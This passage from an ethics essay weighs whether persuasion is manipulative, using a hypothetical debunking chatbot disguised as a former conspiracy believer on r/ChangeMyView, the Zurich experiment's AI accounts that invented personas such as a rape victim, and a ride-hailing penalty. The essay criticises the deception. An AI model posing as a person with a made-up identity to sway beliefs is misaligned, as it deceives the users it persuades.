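Suppose someone sent the conspiracy chatbot into r/ChangeMyView disguised as a former believer. It would use the same accurate facts, and people would come away with truer beliefs. The question about harm would count in its favour, but the question about knowledge would count against it. The scenario is plausible, since the Zurich experiment belonged to a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation.

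The disguise would still make it manipulation. A believer who thinks "he was one of us, and he got out" has been given a false reason, and she may have relied on it most, however good the others are. Renzo's definition covers this, because she would have done the right thing partly for the wrong reason. The good result could perhaps still justify the manipulation if the belief was dangerous and nothing else worked. But the open version does work, at least on people who agree to take part, so the disguise is hard to excuse.

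The Zurich researchers had a somewhat better argument for secrecy, which was that people behave differently when they know they are being studied. That may justify not revealing everything in advance, but it doesn't justify inventing a rape victim. The moderators also said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

Judging a case by power can also give a different answer than judging it by knowledge. Suppose a ride-hailing company announced that any driver who logged off on a Saturday night would get fewer rides for the following week. The company would hide nothing and would not exploit anyone's dislike of missing a target. By the first two questions, this is more respectful than the message about the missing $10. A student who drives for pocket money could accept the penalty and go home.

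A driver with a car loan and no other work might have no acceptable way to refuse. The announcement could be coercive for him if drivers are entitled to be offered rides on equal terms, even though the company is honest about it. A rule that required only disclosure would permit the announcement and might forbid the gentler message.
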